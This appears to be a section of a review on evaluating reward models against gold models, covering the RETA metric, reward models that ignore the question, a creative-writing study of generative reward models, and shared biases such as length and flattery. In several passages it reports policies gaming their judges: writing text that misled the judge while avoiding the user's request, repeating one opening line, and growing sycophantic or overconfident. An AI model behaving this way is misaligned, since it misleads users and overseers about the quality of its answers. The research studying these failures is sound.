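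The results also give a reason to doubt that the correction is worth the noise it adds. Under Value Maximization, the predictions from step 2 alone led to higher gains than the full estimator in all six rows, and their typical error at N = 256 was also smaller in all six. However, the prediction model had learned from correct and incorrect answers to 3,500 similar problems, which many developers won't have. The correction is best seen as protection against a bad prediction model. In a simulation where the predictions badly overrated some rare, poor answers, using them alone did harm in every run, while the full estimator led to good choices.

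### Scoring the top share of responses

Best-of-N judges a reward model by one response per prompt. *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging it by a larger group of responses. The paper's metric, reliability at η (RETA), takes the fraction η of responses that the reward model scores highest. It divides their average gold score by the average gold score of all responses to the same prompt, then averages this ratio over prompts, so random selection gives 1.

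Suppose eight responses, ordered from the reward model's highest score to its lowest, have gold scores of 4, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 5 and 4. Their average gold score is 6. With η = 1/4, the top two average 6.5, so RETA is 1.08. Best-of-8 selects the first response, whose gold score of 4 is tied for the lowest.

Chen and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each of 100 prompts from Llama 2 7B Chat. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 10, which cost about $200 in total. They tested ten reward models, including four of those shown here. Accuracy is measured on human comparisons from the dataset that supplied the prompts, and the last column compares each RETA with the 1.184 that GPT-4's own ranking achieves.

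| Reward model | Accuracy | RETA at η = 1/4 | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-7B | 70.6% | 1.063 | 34% |
| Deberta-0.3B | 71.7% | 1.061 | 33% |
| RAFT-3B | 83.3% | 1.036 | 20% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 63.2% | 1.032 | 18% |

RAFT-3B had by far the highest accuracy of the ten but came ninth on RETA. Its developers had trained it specifically for this dataset, and Chen and colleagues suspect that test data leaked into its training.

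They object that best-of-N is unstable. One of their reward models came ninth of ten when the models were compared by the gold rank of their first choice, but second when they were compared by the gold rank of their second choice. Chance could easily cause such a jump when the comparison uses only one response from each of 100 prompts. Averaging 64 responses per prompt removes most of that noise.

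It also makes the test much easier. A response from the top quarter of a ranking is at the 87.5th percentile on average, which is also the average position of a best-of-7 pick. So RETA at η = 1/4 tests about as much selection pressure as best-of-7. Matching best-of-256 would require an η of about 0.8%, or two responses out of 256, which would bring back most of the noise. This matters for a model like Deberta-0.3B, which beat Starling-7B when η was above about a third but chose worse responses as η approached zero. A developer might prefer Deberta-0.3B for picking the top half of a batch as training examples, but not for choosing a single response to show users.

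Chen and colleagues also report that RETA agrees well with how often the selected responses beat GPT-4's own answers. This is unsurprising, because both measures used the same top quarter and the same judge. RETA also divides by the average score, which only makes sense if the scores have a meaningful zero, and a gold reward model's scores can average zero or less. Dividing the gain by the possible gain, as in the last column, avoids this problem.

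### Reward models that never see the question

A reward model can also do well on best-of-N without judging whether a response answers the question. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, deleted the question from the reward model's input, so that it scored the solution alone. They compared its rankings of 4, 8, 16 or 32 solutions per problem with and without the question. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings stayed high, and it was higher than after any other change they tried, such as deleting half of the solution. It also rose with the number of solutions, though Spearman correlations tend to do that anyway.

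They also ran best-of-N with the altered inputs, either deleting the question or replacing it with one from a different problem. The table gives accuracy averaged over four mathematics benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math 7B wrote the solutions for the two Skywork reward models, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model wrote them for the other two.

| Reward model | N | No selection | Normal input | Question deleted | Wrong question |
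|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 4 | 64.4 | 66.2 | 65.3 | 65.0 |
| Skywork 1.5B | 8 | 64.4 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 65.2 |
| Skywork 1.5B | 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork 7B | 4 | 64.4 | 65.8 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| Skywork 7B | 8 | 64.4 | 66.7 | 65.8 | 64.4 |
| Skywork 7B | 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama 8B, whole-solution | 4 | 24.8 | 31.8 | 29.8 | 25.4 |
| Llama 8B, whole-solution | 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
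| Llama 8B, step-by-step | 4 | 24.8 | 29.5 | 29.1 | 23.1 |
| Llama 8B, step-by-step | 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

At N = 16, deleting the question lowered the Skywork reward models' best-of-N scores by less than half a percentage point. But selection with the full input had gained only two or three points, so a drop larger than that gain would have made selection worse than random. The Llama results are more informative because there was more to gain. Deleting the question did reduce the gain at N = 8, but the two Llama reward models kept 71% and 77% of it.

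Giving the Llama reward models the wrong question eliminated their gains, so they don't simply ignore the question when they have one. A reward model may often be able to detect a mistake from the solution alone, because a solution usually repeats the problem's numbers and conditions. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly check whether the text is consistent with itself and with the question, if there is one.

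Gui and colleagues found much the same with two other reward models on 500 mathematics problems, each with 256 answers. Hiding the question while keeping the chat format lowered rank accuracy from 0.81 to 0.79 for a Skywork model and from 0.74 to 0.70 for a Tulu model. Removing the chat format as well lowered the Tulu model's rank accuracy to 0.58. Its best-of-N accuracy then peaked at N = 4 and was six points lower at N = 256. Some of the effect of deleting a question can therefore come from the unfamiliar format, so a careful test should keep the format unchanged.

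A good best-of-N score can hide from a developer that a reward model doesn't recognize when a flawless solution answers the wrong problem. If the policy rarely misreads questions, such solutions hardly ever appear among its samples, so this fault barely affects the score. Reinforcement learning could make them common, because the policy can earn the same reward by solving an easier problem than the one it was given. The Focus questions in RewardBench 2 test for this fault directly.

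## A 2026 creative-writing study that questioned its own gold model

Short stories have no answer key, so an experiment on stories depends heavily on its gold model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, by Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, reports such an experiment, in which the type of reward model that agreed more with the gold model usually trained the worse policy. The paper also gives several reasons to doubt its gold model.

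### Reward models that answer directly or reason first

The reward models in this study are generative, meaning they write a verdict on which of two stories is better instead of giving a score. The gold model is Qwen3-32B, which Raychev and colleagues fine-tuned on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit. Both stories in a pair respond to the same prompt, and the one with more votes counts as better. On 1,000 held-out pairs, the gold model picked the story with more votes 79% of the time.

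The gold model then labelled about 22,000 other pairs, and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters were trained on those labels. The direct-answer proxies write only A or B and learned by imitating the gold model's verdicts. The reasoning proxies write an analysis first and were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded final verdicts that matched the gold model's but did not check the analysis.

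The researchers then used each proxy to train a Qwen3 policy by online DPO. The policy wrote two new stories for a prompt, the proxy picked the better one, and DPO updated the policy on that pair before it wrote the next ones. Every ten steps, the researchers saved the policy's stories for a fixed set of prompts. They used the gold model to compare these stories in pairs and converted the results into Elo ratings on the same scale as Arena scores.

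### Higher agreement, lower ratings

Reasoning proxies agreed with gold more often than direct-answer proxies at every size. Reinforcement learning raised the agreement of a 4-billion-parameter reasoning proxy from 60.0% to 83.2%. But in seven of eight matched settings, the direct-answer proxy produced the policy with the higher peak gold score. Positive gaps in this table favour the direct-answer proxy.

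| Policy | Proxy | Gap between peaks, Elo (95% interval) | Gap between averages of the best five snapshots (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 (−134 to 49) | −19 (−59 to 25) |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 (43 to 176) | 94 (48 to 134) |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 (−32 to 104) | 24 (−2 to 65) |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 (104 to 239) | 159 (133 to 214) |
| 4B | 4B | 135 (49 to 241) | 141 (93 to 189) |
| 4B | 8B | 41 (−67 to 143) | 25 (−18 to 88) |
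| 4B | 14B | 269 (128 to 488) | 193 (134 to 257) |
| 8B | 4B | 302 (158 to 573) | 243 (189 to 343) |

The average gap between peaks is 126 points, so the direct-answer side should win about 67% of comparisons. Five of the eight intervals lie above zero on either measure.

These intervals account only for the limited number of gold comparisons, not for how much the gaps would change if the researchers retrained the proxies or policies. Each setting has one run of each kind. Four of the eight settings use 4-billion-parameter proxies, so a single bad reasoning proxy could affect half of the table. Ratings also jump between snapshots, so a 41-point gap between two peaks could easily come from one lucky snapshot. In a related comparison, one policy's rating fell from 577 to 501 within ten training steps while another's rose from 414 to 542.

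Raychev and colleagues also compared checkpoints from the training of one reasoning proxy. Its agreement with gold was 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy. With 1,000 test pairs, the approximate 95% intervals for agreement are 76.7% to 81.7% and 79.9% to 84.7%. Both checkpoints judged the same pairs, so the difference in agreement is more certain than the overlap between the intervals suggests. But the paper gives no interval for the difference between the two policies, so it isn't clear whether the 250-step version would train the better policy again.

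A proxy that judges Reddit stories well may still misjudge what the policy writes during training. In one run with a reasoning proxy, the proxy's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while the gold model's rating fell from 803 to 501. Across the eight settings, policies lost an average of 130 points from their peak to the end of training with reasoning proxies and 60 with direct-answer proxies.

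### A gold model that resembles the winners

Gold is also a direct-answer model, a design the researchers chose to save compute. It shares a training method and model family with the direct-answer proxies. Fine-tuning on Reddit stories may change a model's verdicts mainly on similar texts. On the unusual stories that a policy writes late in training, gold and these proxies might both fall back on the preferences of the original Qwen3 models. Gold would then rate policies highly for satisfying those preferences, whether or not people share them. Raychev and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis that their data can't test.

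Shared model family alone is a weaker explanation for the gap. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies and proxies from several model families and found that a proxy overrates its own family's responses by about 0.1 standard deviations, but that optimization did not increase this advantage. Every policy in the story experiment is a Qwen3 model, so a fixed advantage would raise the scores on both sides equally and leave the gap unchanged.

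The match in format is harder to dismiss, because an experiment with a reasoning gold model had the opposite result. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold model and trained Qwen3 proxies on the scores it gave to general chat responses. This table shows agreement as Krippendorff's alpha times 100, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

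| Proxy | Agreement with gold | Gold's rating of the policies late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, 14B | 87.8 | Low |
| Direct answer, 14B, with marking criteria written by gold | 89.7 | Low |
| Reasoning, 8B, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Low |
| Reasoning, 4B, imitated gold's reasoning first | 85.9 | High |
| Reasoning, 8B, imitated gold's reasoning first | 89.3 | High |

The successful proxies all learned to reach verdicts the way the gold model does, but their agreement with gold doesn't distinguish them from the others. The direct-answer proxies in the story experiment also learned gold's way of reaching verdicts, while the reasoning proxies had no gold reasoning to imitate because the gold model there doesn't write any. The two studies also differ in task and training algorithm, so this pattern is only suggestive, but it fits the suspicion that resemblance to gold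 matters more than format.

High gold ratings also did not guarantee good responses. Liu and colleagues read 100 responses from one highly rated policy and found that it consistently avoided the user's request and wrote text that misled the judge. Changing gold's instructions did not fix this. The same policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Gold came from a different model family than the proxies, so that precaution does not rule out such failures. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, which may be one reason the same misleading text worked on both.

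### The second judge

Raychev and colleagues ran a small audit with a different judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. In two settings with a 4-billion-parameter policy, they picked each policy's snapshot with the highest gold rating. The judge compared the two policies' stories on 40 prompts per setting, in random order and without labels showing which proxy had trained each policy. The last column below converts the gaps in gold ratings into expected win rates.

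| Proxy size | Wins for the direct-answer side | 95% interval | Win rate implied by gold's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 17 of 40 (42.5%) | 28.5% to 57.8% | 69% |
| 14B | 25 of 40 (62.5%) | 47.0% to 75.8% | 82% |
| Both | 42 of 80 (52.5%) | 41.7% to 63.1% | 75% |

The audit doesn't settle which side writes better stories, because the combined interval includes 50%, and the researchers call it inconclusive. But it does cast doubt on the size of the advantage. The gold model's ratings imply about 60 wins in 80 comparisons, while the second judge gave 42. The two results are compatible only if the true gaps are near the low ends of their intervals, which would imply a win rate of about 62%.

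The audit doesn't show which judge is right. The second judge followed written criteria that gold wasn't given, including an instruction not to favour length. It also judged each pair only once, so a preference for the first or second position would add noise. But both judges are direct-answer Qwen3 models, which should have made them more likely to agree. A judge from an unrelated family, or a group of human readers, would have been a harder test of the main result.

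### One opening line in 94% of stories

When the policy and proxy both have 4 billion parameters, 94% of the direct-answer side's stories at its peak began with the same line. Of the audit's two settings, this is the only one where the second judge gave the direct-answer side fewer than half of the wins.

Gold compares two stories at a time, so it can't detect when a policy opens every story the same way. A person might enjoy the line once and be tired of it by the fifth story. The rating measures how often individual stories win, so a policy can raise it by starting every story with an opening that gold prefers. Stories from policies trained with reasoning proxies also became more alike, but in this setting they repeated fewer lines. The repeated line doesn't prove that gold misjudged any particular story, but it is a reason to doubt that the top-rated policy is the best writer.

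### Comparing gold with its untrained parent

Raychev and colleagues propose comparing the gold model with the original Qwen3-32B, before fine-tuning, to test whether gold reverts to older preferences. Both models would judge the same pairs of human, early-policy and late-policy stories, with controls for presentation order and invalid verdicts.

Suppose the gold model and the model it was fine-tuned from agreed on 65% of the human pairs but 90% of the late policy pairs. Fine-tuning on Reddit votes would then have had little effect on the comparisons that decided the experiment. If the two models also agreed on only 65% of the late policy pairs, the hypothesis would lose most of its support. This check needs no further training or human labels, but it can't show which stories people would prefer, because the two models could agree and both be right.

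### Biases that people, gold and proxies share

Even a gold model that reproduced human choices perfectly would reflect whatever influences those choices. In Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, 1,396 people said which qualities mattered to them in AI responses, then rated 29,347 responses. Length, formatting and refusals, which the survey hadn't asked about, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text measures of the qualities it had asked about. As with the Arena votes, part of the effect of length may be due to real quality.

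Flattery is a similar case. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to measure how strongly responses in three human preference datasets agreed with the user. The preferred response was more often the more agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Much of this preference appeared where the user was right. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment, so how much a gold model rewards flattery could depend on its training dataset. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that optimization increases flattery when flattering responses are overrepresented among those with the highest rewards.

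Reward models can also exaggerate a human preference or acquire one that people lack. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite responses, adding length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness one at a time. Reward models and AI judges disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the resulting pairs. On average, the features correlated at 0.36 with a reward model's choices and at −0.12 with people's. Lists were an exception, because people liked them too. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one response had a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. All four reward models in the study were trained on the same dataset. If one of them served as gold for another, a shared bias toward jargon would count as agreement.

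Averaging two gold models, like averaging proxies, doesn't remove errors that both make. Wang and colleagues averaged two Skywork reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including these two. When the user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could answer correctly, the Qwen-based model favoured the wrong answer 24% of the time, the Llama-based one 31%, and the worst of the five 63%. Several newer reward models also overcorrected for length and ranked short wrong answers above long correct ones.

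But a biased gold model can still reveal the same bias in a weaker proxy. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the averaged gold score was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower for responses that followed a user's wrong suggestion than for those that didn't. The proxies scored both about equally.

High overall agreement with people can hide low agreement on the cases that matter most. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) used a group of gold judges to help identify when AI judges unfairly favour their own responses. People agreed with these gold judges on 80.2% of all cases, but on only 43.8% of those in the bias category. The 79% agreement in the story experiment is also an average, and it covers only stories written by people. *CHARM* (2025) found that reward models overrate some language models relative to their Chatbot Arena ratings, and that the overrated models had all undergone preference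 optimization. A gold model has to evaluate models of this kind.

### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* how removing such a bias can go wrong. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning, using one of the same Skywork reward models, and subtracted a penalty for every token. The strongest penalty shortened the average response from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the policy's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. Each setting had four runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

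This probably happened because reward models tend to penalize expressions of doubt. Once length was also penalized, the model could easily keep its reward high by dropping hedges. The rise in confidence is small, and the loss of accuracy is more serious. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the correction a success.

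Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score based only on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the researcher knows the true reward of every response. Their proof changes only the starting policy and keeps the reward model, the correction and the test set the same. Every test score stays the same, but optimization leads to different results. This limit applies to rank correlation with a gold model on stored responses.

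The study also retested a published correction for length bias. On prompts from AlpacaEval, the correction reduced the average strength of the pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, all four leading reward models now favoured shorter ones, and for three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before.

To detect substitution, they recommend running best-of-N or a short training run with at least two starting policies, and tracking at least length, confidence and flattery. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reports enough to rule substitution out. A gold score alone wouldn't rule it out, because a gold model that overrates confidence would score the new bias as an improvement.

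### Why researchers use gold models anyway

The story experiment would have been unaffordable with human judges. Its 16 main runs produced about 750 policy snapshots. Judging them all would have cost $1.8 million at 2,400 votes per snapshot and Lambert's minimum price of a dollar per vote. The real price would probably be higher, because each vote requires reading two whole stories. Wang and colleagues used gold scores for 111,515 training pairs, 768,000 best-of-N samples and about 360,000 responses written during their 12 main training runs.

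That volume lets researchers follow a policy through training instead of testing it once at the end. Wang and colleagues could show that the gold score stopped rising while the proxy score kept rising, and that the gold score did not support 41% to 66% of the final proxy gain. They also took more precautions than most. Their two gold models' scores had a correlation of 0.925 on reference responses, and judges from two other model families agreed with the combined gold score on 85% to 87% of pairs.

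A frozen gold model also lets another laboratory apply the same standard to new policies years later, whereas a new group of labellers may have different tastes. If researchers come to doubt the original gold model, they can rescore the stored responses, as Raychev and colleagues did in their audit.

The third advantage is that the target is known, because the gold model defines the task when it supplies the labels. Even if the gold model's preferences don't reflect good taste, the story experiment shows that a proxy can agree with them more often on fixed pairs and yet do worse at training a policy towards them. It doesn't show that training with direct-answer reward models produces better stories, and a reasoning gold model might have reversed the ranking.

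As in the 2022 OpenAI experiment, the gold model can't reveal errors it shares with the proxies, but a small human test of the final policies could. For the 4-billion-parameter proxies, the gold model's ratings imply that the direct-answer side would win about 69% of comparisons. If people preferred it that often, 100 comparisons would almost certainly be enough to distinguish the result from an even split. They would cost $100 to $1,000 at Lambert's prices.
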